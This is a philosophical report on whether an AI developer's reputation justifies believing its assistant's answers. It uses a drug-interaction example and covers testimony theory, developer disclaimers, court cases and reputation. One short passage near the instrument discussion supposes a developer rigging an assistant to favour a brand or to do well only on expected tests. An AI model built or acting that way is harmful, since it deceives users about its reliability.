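# When a developer's reputation justifies relying on its AI model

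## The question and the ideas it rests on

People often accept what an AI model tells them because a well-regarded company made it. Whether that is a good reason is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Epistemologists have long asked when one person is justified in believing something because another person said it. With an AI model, the statement comes from the model, but the reputation belongs to its developer, the company or group that trained it.

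Suppose a user takes a blood pressure tablet every morning and wants to add an ordinary painkiller for a bad back. She asks an AI assistant whether she can take the two together, and the answer is yes. She knows no pharmacology, so she cannot check the explanation that comes with the answer. She believes the answer because she thinks highly of the company that developed the assistant.

Her situation is common. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. It also found that 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell whether what chatbots told them about health was true. Her question is also harder than it looks, because a "yes" that is right for most people may be wrong for someone with weak kidneys. *Performance of a domain-specific large language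 model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes a psychiatric model, MIND, that generally did not answer questions about drug interactions. The paper defends this on the grounds that most such questions depend heavily on the patient's circumstances and belong with a clinician.

If the user spelled out her reasoning, it would run like this:

- (a) The developer is well regarded.
- (b) That regard reflects the developer's real record of making models that answer correctly.
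- (c) The record carries over to this model, in this version, and to questions of this kind.
- (d) So the answer is probably right.

Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), distinguishes a real expert, who holds a substantial body of truths in a field and can use them to answer new questions, from a "reputational expert", whom people widely believe to be a real one. Someone can be either without being the other. Similarly, a company's epistemic reputation, meaning what a community takes it to be worth as a source of knowledge, may not match its actual worth.

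A developer's reputation may be deserved and still not cover the question being asked. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested the three chatbots on drug-information questions in Thai. ChatGPT was fully correct on general product information and adverse effects, while Gemini and Copilot did better on pharmacology. All three did poorly on medicines for children and on herbal supplements. Four questions per category are too few to rank the companies, but the results show why "good at medicine" is too broad a description of a developer's record.

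The "probably" in the conclusion matters too. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports a test in which two chatbots answered patients' questions about 20 oral cancer drugs and researchers scored the statements against specialist fact sheets. Mean accuracy was 97.6% for Gemini and 92.7% for Copilot, which is high but still leaves room for a wrong statement about a dangerous drug.

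Good grounds also don't justify a belief unless the person holds it because of them. Suppose the user knows the results of careful comparisons of the developer's models, but believes this answer because it is confident and well written, or because she always believes the assistant. She would have believed a wrong answer in the same prose just as readily. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for the condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation. The paper also argues that a language model cannot form or revise beliefs, and so is not the kind of thing that could deserve trust. Even if that is true, the user can still infer from the developer's record whether to believe the answer, just as a thermometer maker's record bears on whether to believe a reading although the thermometer has no beliefs.

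### Reliance, trust and deference

To rely on something, such as a thermometer, is to act or reason on the assumption that it will perform as expected. Reliance requires no goodwill on either side, so people can rely on ladders and on rivals whose habits they know. Trust, as many philosophers use the word, adds an expectation that the other party will honour a commitment, which is why people can feel betrayed by a broken promise but not by a broken ladder. To defer is to accept a claim because of its source, without judging the claim on its merits.

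In the medicine case, the user defers to the answer and relies on the model. If she trusts anyone, it is the company. This distinction fits the view of Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, that chatbots are cognitive artifacts, or tools people use in thinking. It also reveals a weakness in her reasoning, because she could be right to trust the company's intentions but wrong to trust its competence.

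People can mistake reasons for using an assistant for reasons to believe it. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), most of the people who had turned to AI for health information wanted quick and immediate advice, and 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. A clinic may also buy from a large developer to have someone to blame if an answer does harm. These practical reasons can make it sensible to consult the assistant, but they don't make its answers more likely to be correct, for example about whether two medicines are safe together.

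Epistemic justification means having good enough grounds for thinking a claim true, whatever the practical benefits of believing it. Someone can have good practical reasons to act on an answer without good enough grounds for believing it, or the reverse. If the pharmacy is shut and her back is in spasm, the user might reasonably take the painkiller even though she thinks the answer is only likely to be right. If a mistake could kill her, she might reasonably wait for the pharmacist even though she thinks the answer is right.

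### Two views of testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for cases where one person tells another something and the hearer may believe it because they were told. The term covers a stranger's directions as well as a witness's evidence in court. Whether AI output counts as testimony is disputed. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), for example, holds that a language model inherits the artifacts of testimonial practice but lacks the standing of a testifier. Theories of human testimony still provide the standards that any such source would have to meet, so this report treats AI output as testimony for now.

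Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive evidence that the source is reliable. The view goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* that our confidence in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Hume thought that one thing is evidence of another only because experience has regularly joined them, and he saw no reason to exempt testimony from that rule. In the modern version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and must have no unanswered reason to think it false.

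The best argument for reductionism is that the alternative permits gullibility. If readers did not need positive reasons to believe a claim, they could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger just because they had no reason to doubt him. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argues that if a significant share of Fs are not G, nobody should conclude that something is G just because it is F. False assertions are quite common, and on some subjects very common, so the fact that someone asserted something is not enough to justify believing it.

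Fricker asks hearers to assess a speaker's sincerity and competence, but not to run a background check. A hearer who stays alert for signs of deceit may presume that a speaker is sincere. She may also presume that he is competent on matters people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. For other matters, including drug interactions, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. On Fricker's view, then, a user who believes a claim about drug interactions only because the assistant made it is not justified, and the developer's reputation is an obvious candidate for the missing evidence.

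Reputation is an awkward candidate, though, because most people learn of it through hearsay. The user has heard that the company's models are good but has not measured them herself. A reductionist who insists on reasons independent of testimony would reject her evidence. Fricker requires less. She thinks it is hopeless to try to justify testimony as a whole without relying on testimony, and asks only that the evidence for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion not assume what it is meant to show. Reviews by people with no tie to the developer could meet that standard, unlike the developer's own advertising.

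Fricker also argues that the best way to judge a speaker is to work out why he said what he said, and that this explanation should override a record of past successes. This is easy enough with a friend. But the user has no comparable explanation of why the model produced a particular sentence, and no face or tone of voice to read, so she has to rely on the track record.

Anti-reductionists think this asks too much. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what others say. He wrote that even with the greatest liars, "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times" (quoted in Diller 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*). C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book did much to revive the subject, placed testimony alongside perception and memory, so that "Jones told me" is as proper an answer to "How do you know?" as "I saw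 it". On this view, hearers may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it.

Their strongest argument is that hardly anyone could pass the reductionist test. Nobody has time to verify enough facts to confirm from scratch that testimony about medicine or history is mostly true, and checking one informant against another still relies on testimony. Small children learn from their parents without evidence that their parents are reliable. A traveller who asks the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the first passer-by. Fricker greatly weakens the point about verification by narrowing the test to particular speakers on particular occasions, but the children and the traveller are still difficult cases for her view.

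Fricker's general theory also faces an objection from psychology. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) uses research on lie detection to argue that hearers who monitor speakers for trustworthiness do no better than hearers who trust blindly. This objection matters less for the medicine case because it counts against reading people's manner for signs of deceit. The user wants to know whether a source with no manner to read gets drug interactions right, and records of its past answers can help settle that.

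Tyler Burge has tried to show why default belief is rational. His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument in two steps: intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is a sign of truth. One objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replies that reason's function is to present truth regardless of private interest, so a liar is not fully rational. Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts this defence of it, because a thing can have a function it seldom fulfils, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs though hardly any do so.

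If the default covers AI assistants, the user is entitled to believe the answer at once, without considering the developer's reputation. Whether it covers them depends on the version of anti-reductionism. Reid's version rests on a natural human inclination to tell the truth, and a language model is not human. Burge's version applies to any rational source, human or not, so the question is whether intelligible text is still a sign of reason when a machine trained on human writing can produce it in any quantity.

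Even a default that covered AI would lapse for anyone who knows that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with complete assurance. Such a user has a reason for doubt and needs something to answer it, which a good record might provide. For her, the two schools require much the same evidence. The default also doesn't help when she asks two assistants from different companies the same question and gets opposite answers. Goldman points out that a hearer cannot be entitled to believe two speakers who contradict each other, and must look at what she knows about each.

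In a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) applies these theories to AI and reaches a similar conclusion. DuVall finds immediate, automatic trust in a language model unjustified under reductionism, anti-reductionism and a dualist view that places requirements on both speaker and hearer, but allows that a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances.

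### Justification, defeaters and evidence about the source

Suppose two users get the same correct answer. One has studied the developer's record carefully. The other has never thought about it, but happens to use an assistant that is almost always right about drug interactions. Internalists hold that justification depends on grounds the believer has access to, so they favour the first user. Externalists hold that it depends on whether the belief came from a process that reliably produces truths, whether or not the believer knows this, so they can approve of both. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the internalist standard for beliefs drawn from chatbots. Fricker leans the same way, since she requires a believer to be able to defend her belief, if only by replying that she "can tell" about such things. The word "warrant" is useful here because it covers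 both kinds of support, including support the believer could not state. Reputation looks like an internalist ground, since the user can cite it when challenged. Externalists ask how often people who believe this company's model on similar matters end up with the truth, which the user cannot work out by reflection.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If a pharmacist tells the user that the two medicines clash, the user gains a reason to think the assistant's answer is false. If the user learns instead that the assistant was running on an outdated model, she has no new reason to think the medicines clash, but the answer now gives her less reason to think they do not. Goldman gives an example of this second kind, in which a man calls out the make and colour of passing cars to a listener whose eyes are closed. The listener may believe him until she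 opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. Hume listed several reasons to lower one's confidence in a witness, including contradiction by other witnesses, excessive vehemence, and an interest in what he affirms. A company that sells an assistant has an interest in users believing it. Defeaters can themselves be defeated, as when the pharmacist turns out to have misheard the name of the drug. Philosophers disagree about how hard a hearer must look for defeaters. Some anti-reductionists require her to stay alert for them. Fricker replies that constantly looking for signs of unreliability is hardly different from assessing the speaker, which Fricker already requires of hearers.

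Second-order evidence is evidence about how reliable a source is, rather than about whether its claim is true. A juror who learns that an eyewitness has good eyesight and was at the scene has better reason to believe the witness, despite learning nothing directly about who committed the crime. Goldman imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether to believe it depends a good deal on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. A developer's reputation is second-order evidence, and for a user who cannot weigh the pharmacology it may be nearly all the evidence she has. She cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer is one of the source's mistakes. She also needs to keep it separate from what she knows about the medicines, as Fricker insists, because otherwise she could not say which should outweigh the other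 when a reliable source tells her something she has strong grounds to think false.

### Who stands behind the answer

Several parties may have shaped what the user reads, though she credits "the company". The developer trained the model and has probably released many versions, and a test of one version may reveal little about the next. The psychiatry study that included MIND collected its answers in mid-2025, and *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* warns that two of the products tested, ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, have since changed their models and may now answer differently.

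The assistant may also come from a deployer, a firm that offers someone else's model inside its own product. Microsoft built Copilot largely on models from OpenAI, so a user who credits Microsoft for a good answer may be overlooking OpenAI's part in it. Microsoft still deserves some credit, since a deployer chooses the model version, writes its instructions and decides what else it can consult. Copilot and OpenAI's own ChatGPT gave answers of different quality in the Thai test.

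The search tool can fetch web pages for the model to draw on. In that test, according to *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, only Copilot cited its sources. These included Britain's National Health Service, the website Drugs.com, a Thai university's pharmacy faculty, and Pantip, a Thai discussion forum.

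## Whether an AI answer is the developer's word

A pharmacist who says that two medicines are safe together puts her own reputation behind the answer. A patient trusts a blood pressure monitor because its manufacturer has a record of building accurate monitors. An AI answer reads like the pharmacist's statement but comes from a machine, as the monitor's reading does. The developer's honesty and knowledge of medicines both matter if the answer is in effect its word to the user, but only its skill at building models matters if the answer is a reading.

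The difference matters most on the assurance view of testimony, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend. On this view, a person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth and invites the hearer to depend on her. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, describe the resulting justification as resting on the relationship between the two people, and the assurance itself as distinct from evidence. Suppose the user came across a pharmacist's private note saying that the user's two medicines are compatible. The note might be excellent evidence, but the pharmacist would not have assured the user of anything. If the pharmacist told the user the same thing directly, the user could hold the pharmacist responsible for its truth.

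An assurance can still come from someone dishonest or badly informed. A customer who overhears the pharmacist also seems to have as good a reason to believe her as the person she is addressing, though she has assured the eavesdropper of nothing. Paul Faulkner, whose theory of trust Álvarez and Espinosa also discuss, tries to reconnect assurance with evidence. A hearer who trusts a speaker in his sense expects her dependence on the speaker to motivate him to be honest. This expectation is often correct because people who abuse such trust lose credibility, so her trust gives her a reason to believe him. For an AI answer to work this way, the user's dependence would have to motivate someone to be honest.

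### The model as a speaker

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions in the usual theories: a testifier intends to testify, answers to norms of rationality and responsibility, and can be an object of trust as well as reliance. A conversational AI meets none of them, yet people plainly learn things from it. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

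- The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- The user experiences the output much as she would experience the same testimony from a person.

A defibrillator's recorded instructions and a brother's text message read aloud by a phone both fail the second condition. The answer about the painkiller meets all three, but so would an answer from a chatbot that chose "yes" or "no" at random. Freiman's definition also requires the proposition to be true, which doesn't help, because a random chatbot would often be right and a lucky guess is not knowledge. The conditions classify outputs by where they come from and how they strike the user, not by whether they deserve belief. Freiman assigns questions of trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the machine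 but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them.

AI-testimony grew out of "quasi-testimony", a term that Freiman and Boaz Miller had introduced. They asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, reply that if the computer's announcement is an assertion, no "quasi" version is needed. They add that the argument assumes a machine without intentions can assert, which sceptics deny. Álvarez and Espinosa object that testimony belongs to a human practice with its own norms and sanctions, and that machines take no part in this practice.

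Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the model more credit. Developers tune chatbots to be informative. Chatbots also produce questions, warnings and fiction as well as apparent statements of fact, and they often defend, explain or withdraw a claim when a user challenges it. But there are doubts about whether a chatbot understands its words, has beliefs and intentions, keeps track of what its hearer thinks, or falls under the norms of assertion at all. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. A parent can reasonably believe the toddler, but mainly because toddlers are often right about such things. Similarly, the user would want to know how often the assistant is right about drug interactions.

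### Whose reputation is at stake

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that chatbots don't make assertions because nobody can penalise them for being wrong. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, assertion requires that hearers track the asserter's credibility, that the asserter is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the asserter. Users can track a chatbot's accuracy, and developers use human ratings to shape its later answers. But losing credibility is probably bad only for something that is conscious or cares about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a complaint button, which improves its readings without penalising it.

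TsviBT (2025) makes a related complaint in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. TsviBT says that a person who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable she is on different subjects. She should also be open to follow-up questions, and others should be able to trace the claim to whoever first made it. TsviBT argues that nobody has accepted these obligations for text from a language model.

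The essay mainly criticizes people who post such text as if a person had written it. For example, a pharmacist who pastes a chatbot's answer into an email to a patient without checking it is vouching for a claim she doesn't know to be right. A user who asks an assistant a question herself is in a different position, because she knows that no person wrote the answer.

One commenter replied by comparing models with players in a live-action role-playing game, whose characters have no reputations and no beliefs that they honestly try to report. Yet in a game the commenter once joined, people playing magicians solved a real logic puzzle while staying in character. So words can help people find the truth even when nobody vouches for them. The complaint about follow-up questions also applies more to a pasted paragraph than to a live chat, where the user can ask for clarification. And people can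 track a model's accuracy by subject, much as TsviBT wants them to do for each other, and the developer has a stake in that record even though the model has none of its own.

### The company as a speaker

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, suggests that a machine can compose a message while a person or company bears responsibility for it. In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy flour. Lisa deals with the shop and chooses the brand, but she is Bart's proxy, so anyone who wants to know why the family bought that flour should ask him. Law or convention can make a machine a company's proxy in the same way. Where neither does, there may be nobody responsible for what the machine produces.

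On Green and Michel's more exact account, a proxy speaks for someone else, the principal, only if it stays within commitments the principal already has. A state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earns $50,000 before any official opens her file. When an official writes to demand the money, the letter puts that commitment into words. Green and Michel argue that a machine could do the same, and imagine "RobotCops" that stop speeding drivers, ask about the circumstances and choose between a warning and a fine. They conclude that such machines are technologically possible, but this doesn't show that today's chatbots speak for their developers.

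The tax example also differs from the medicine case because each tax demand follows from a rule the state has. The developer has probably adopted no rule that implies this painkiller is safe with that tablet, so the assistant's answer doesn't express a commitment the developer had already made. A company could make such a commitment by adopting a published database of drug interactions as its official position and restricting the assistant to what the database contains. A "yes" from that assistant would be much closer to the company's word.

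One of Williams and Bayne's two objections to proxy accounts is that an ordinary chat has no obvious principal. Bart sent Lisa for flour, but nobody at the company thought about the user's question or chose the reply. A police department might avoid this problem by endorsing everything its system issues, but general-purpose chatbots aren't deployed on those terms.

The other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. A chatbot composes its output, so it is not a mere conduit like someone reading out another person's script. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her principal believes. If a chatbot resembles the spokesperson, it needs the understanding and beliefs that proxy accounts were meant to avoid requiring.

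Nickel could answer the dilemma by saying that the company can be responsible even if the machine asserts nothing. The missing principal is a harder problem, because a company may have to answer for a sentence it never asserted, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people take on in speech are directed at particular other people. So even if the company is liable and the user can sue it, it may not have given her any assurance.

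Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machine output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for that output. The person who vouches for it might be a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator, and needs the right qualifications and some way to tell whether the machine is working. They need not explain how it works, since having watched it perform reliably over time may be enough. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they were unwilling or unable to vouch for. The developer is the obvious candidate to vouch for an AI model's answers, so it matters whether developers do so.

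### What developers promise and what courts decide

Developers mostly decline to vouch for their models' answers. In its consumer terms, Anthropic requires users to acknowledge that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even when their detail makes them look accurate, and tells users not to rely on any output without confirming it independently. Those terms took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Loyal Agents (2026), which archived several developers' terms in April 2026. OpenAI's privacy policy contains a similar warning about factual accuracy, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms and last checked the policy in July 2026.

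Some companies also distance themselves from their models' outputs. In terms quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic warns that outputs may be inconsistent with its views, and Google gives a similar warning about its research assistant, NotebookLM. Google also tells users not to rely on NotebookLM for medical matters. These warnings count against seeing a chatbot as a spokesperson, since a spokesperson's job is to convey the views of whoever she speaks for.

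A developer can also pass responsibility for output to its business customers. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether output is accurate enough for its purpose, so a clinic that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model is responsible for checking the assistant's answers. Yet under its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, OpenAI promises, with some exceptions, to protect customers who build on its models if someone claims that the output infringes intellectual property. OpenAI therefore accepts some responsibility for output, but this protection covers the customer's legal right to use the output, not its accuracy.

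However, what a company has assured its users of depends partly on what they could reasonably take from its product as a whole, so a disclaimer does not settle the matter. Lawyers write disclaimers to limit liability, many users never read them, and the same company may advertise its model's medical test scores. A speaker also cannot always withdraw an assurance in the small print. TsviBT argues that people cannot say afterwards that a claim wasn't serious if listeners could not reasonably have known that at the time.

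Nickel had imagined an airline disowning agreements that its ticketing system made at outdated prices. A similar case arose in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt relied on the airline's website chatbot, which indicated that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although another page of the site ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The case favours the proxy account, but Air Canada was the deployer and the subject was its own fares. It could make the chatbot's statement good by honouring the discount, which no company can do for a wrong answer about whether two medicines are compatible.

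In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia state court ruled for the developer. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the output falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings about errors and had other information about the case, would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown the required fault or any recoverable damages. The court did not rule on the ground that ChatGPT's words were not OpenAI's. But if warnings can stop a reasonable reader from taking output as fact, they also weaken any assurance that the output carries.

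Megan Garcia sued the company behind a chatbot app that her teenage son had used before his suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, and allowed product-liability claims about the app's design to go ahead. A user can't judge from any of these rulings how likely an answer is to be true, since she might be able to recover damages for a false answer and have no claim over an accurate one that she was wise to believe.

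### The answer as a reading

An AI answer can be good evidence even if nobody has given the user their word. Sparrow and Flenady discuss the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot makes no judgement, but a listener who knows it is reliable can infer that something red is nearby. This weakens their claim that machine output gives no reason for belief unless someone vouches for it, because a user who knows that an assistant has done well in tests could draw the same kind of inference from its answer. They would say that the user then takes responsibility for the conclusion herself. That may be right, but the test results are equally strong evidence either way.

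In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) sets out Ernest Sosa's conditions for believing an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as seeing it work repeatedly or hearing from others that it does. A manufacturer's reputation might provide that basis. Freiman and Miller objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so on Sosa's theory nobody could justifiably believe a clock. Iizuka replies that people who look at a clock believe only an approximate time, such as about five to two.

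An assistant that is right 95% of the time is wrong in the other 5% of cases, and a user asking about two medicines can't round off a wrong answer as she could the error of a clock that is always half a second fast. She therefore needs to know the assistant's error rate on questions like hers.

Unlike someone reading a clock, a user may also be able to reject an answer that looks wrong. Iizuka models this with two numbers. Let *a* be the chance that an output is true, and *b* the chance that the user correctly recognises it as true or false. If she believes only the outputs she judges true, the chance that a belief she forms this way is true is

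ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, the result is about 93%, so an expert can do well with a mediocre source. The user in the medicine case knows no pharmacology. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, *b* is 50% and the formula reduces to *a*, which means her belief is only as reliable as the assistant.

The developer's honesty still matters on the instrument view. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer paying engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. The designers intend to deceive, though the device does not. Green and Michel recall that Volkswagen designed cars to detect emissions tests and mask their exhaust emissions during them. A dishonest developer could similarly tilt an assistant towards one brand of painkiller, or tune it to do well only on tests the developer expected. In the second case, good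 test results would mislead the user about the answers she gets at home.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) gives another account of how people can learn from a machine that asserts nothing. Mallory argues that chatbot output is literally meaningless on most theories of meaning, because the machine has no communicative intentions and follows no linguistic conventions. On Mallory's account, users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. Such games can teach people about the real world. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where Crotone is by pretending that Italy is a boot.

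Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots as equivalent to calculators, even though chatbots come closer to real linguistic agency. Whichever view is right, make-believe explains how the user understands the answer but gives her no reason to believe it. The remark about the boot is informative because Crotone really is there, and someone who wrongly placed it at the heel would be engaging in the same make-believe. Mallory separates the question of how users understand an answer from whether they should believe it, and allows that different chatbots deserve different levels of confidence.

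### Which reputation the user needs

If the model testifies, the user should ask whether this model gets drug interactions right, and the company's honesty matters only through its influence on the model. If the company speaks through the model, its honesty matters directly, as a pharmacist's would. But honesty helps only when the speaker has a belief to convey, and the company probably has no view about the user's two medicines. On the instrument and make-believe accounts, she needs a developer that has a reputation for building accurate products and is honest enough not to have rigged them.

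The developer does give its own word when it publishes claims about the model, such as how often the model answered medical questions correctly in a test. People at the company chose those words and can defend them. A reputation for honesty directly supports such a claim, which in turn gives the user some reason to believe the model's answer about the painkiller.

The choice of theory therefore affects whom she can blame more than what evidence she needs. A company could sincerely guarantee every answer without knowing how accurate its model is, or disclaim every answer from a model that is almost always right. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that redefining testimony to fit AI does little to settle when people should rely on it, and suggests treating an AI as if it were a human testifier where the comparison is useful. The user can ask how often the assistant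 is right about drug interactions, as she might about a pharmacist, but she can't assume that a sense of professional duty would make the assistant admit ignorance.

The theories differ more for a user who knows nothing about chatbots. An anti-reductionist may say she can believe testimony at once, whereas Sosa's conditions require her to have some reason to think an instrument is reliable. The difference disappears once she knows that chatbots make confident mistakes.

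## How a good reputation counts as evidence

Step (b) of the user's reasoning assumes that the developer's reputation reflects its record. Whether that is true depends on how reputations form and what keeps them accurate.

Gloria Origgi, who did most of the early philosophical work on reputation, defined it in 2012 as "social information about the value of people, systems and processes that release information". Her definition covers both a model and the company that built it. In *Wiser Together*, Jarczewski (2025) adopts her idea and asks when people are justified in beliefs they form by trusting a reputation, a question Origgi had largely left open.

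### Reputation as a signal

Jarczewski compares a society to a metro system, where well-placed stations and punctual trains are of little use if passengers can't find the right platform. Likewise, a society may have plenty of knowledgeable people, but others can learn from them only if they can identify them. People use reputation to do this, as passengers use signs to find a platform. A man who wants to know about Catalan Romanesque reliquaries asks Thomas rather than Martin because the man's friends believe that Thomas has a doctorate in art history and has answered such questions well before. For news of a friend in hospital, he believes Kate, who is known for prudence, over Matt, who is known for exaggerating. He doesn't investigate any of these people himself, because his community has already done so.

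On this account, an epistemic reputation is the standing a person, group or institution has in a community because of its "epistemic profile". The profile includes what the source knows and how well grounded that knowledge is, as well as the source's abilities and character traits, such as honesty, clarity and a willingness to admit limits.

The fact that people rely on reputation doesn't show that they are right to. To get from one to the other, Jarczewski borrows an account of functions from the philosopher Peter Graham. On that account, a trait has a certain function in a system if four things are true:

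- The system has differentiated parts and organises itself.
- The trait has the effect in question within the system.
- By having that effect in the past, the trait helped the system to maintain itself.
- The trait is still there at least partly for that reason.

Jarczewski argues that reputation has the function of signalling who is worth believing. Hearts, similarly, have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept animals alive, which is partly why animals still have hearts. Communities organise themselves, and reputations in them do signal who knows what. This has helped communities by letting their members learn things without checking every source, and people still go by reputation partly because it has worked. If reputations had systematically misled people, their plans would have kept failing, and they would have gone back to judging sources for themselves.

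Graham also holds that if a way of forming beliefs has the function of reliably producing true ones, the beliefs it produces when it works normally have some warrant. Jarczewski concludes that someone who believes a well-reputed source is justified unless she has a defeater. He calls this entitlement "quite weak". It is enough for justification but doesn't guarantee knowledge.

The argument depends on people noticing when a reputation has misled them. A restaurant that makes its customers ill soon loses its good reputation. But if the assistant is wrong about the user's two medicines, the harm may come slowly, and she may never connect it with the answer. She may also come to no harm and recommend the assistant to her friends. So the visible failures that are supposed to keep reputations accurate are rarer for this kind of question. The argument also supports the general practice of going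 by reputation, which can be sound even if a particular company owes its good reputation to its size or advertising.

Jarczewski's definition mentions institutions, but he discusses individuals and says in a footnote that groups and institutions would need a more detailed treatment. This gap matters for AI developers. Thomas knows about reliquaries, is honest about what he knows, and gives the answer himself. But a developer may employ honest and knowledgeable people and still release a model that gets drug interactions wrong. A useful profile of a developer would therefore have to include how accurate its models have been and how openly it has reported their mistakes.

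### When a reputation misleads

According to Jarczewski, a reputation works well only if it starts from accurate information and the community has an effective way to correct it. Correction can make up for inaccurate initial information, because people who keep track of a source's successes and failures will eventually revise a mistaken opinion of it. For an AI developer, the information includes test results and users' experiences as well as the company's own publicity. For correction to happen, someone must discover the errors, and the people who praised the model must hear about them.

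Jarczewski contrasts two people who trust sources that don't deserve it. Bill, whom he adapts from the philosopher Mona Simion, stubbornly supports "President Dump". He ignores all the evidence against Dump, including the times he believed Dump and turned out to be wrong. Alec grew up in a secluded sect that reveres its guru as an authority on everything. The guru gives wrong answers to questions outside his competence, and Alec can check them only by asking other people, whose word counts for little against the guru's. Jarczewski thinks that Alec's false beliefs are justified because he reasons properly from the only evidence he has, but that Bill's are unjustified because he and people like him maintain Dump's reputation by refusing to respond to evidence. An externalist would judge Alec more harshly than Jarczewski does.

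The user can't check the pharmacology, just as Alec can't check the guru. But she could look up an independent test of the assistant in a few minutes. If she had read that the assistant did badly on drug questions and dismissed the result, she would be more like Bill.

Reputations can also mislead when someone tampers with them. In Jarczewski's example, a corrupt wine reviewer inflates the scores of certain producers. Buyers can still reasonably consult wine ratings as long as most ratings track quality. The fraud is profitable only because buyers trust the ratings. If it became pervasive, they would stop trusting the ratings and the system would collapse. This is reassuring for wine because people taste it after they buy it. Ratings of a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying it could stay wrong for much longer.

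### What a reputation sums up

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's objections
- whether other experts agree
- how people qualified to judge experts rate them, including through degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

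Jarczewski suggests that a reputation mainly conveys the ratings and the track record. This saves the user from gathering them herself, but she has to look elsewhere to learn whether the explanation that came with the answer is sound and whether other sources agree that her two medicines are compatible. A good reputation may also hide a conflict of interest. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had funded. A developer's reputation should likewise carry less weight to the extent that it comes from tests the developer ran on its own models.

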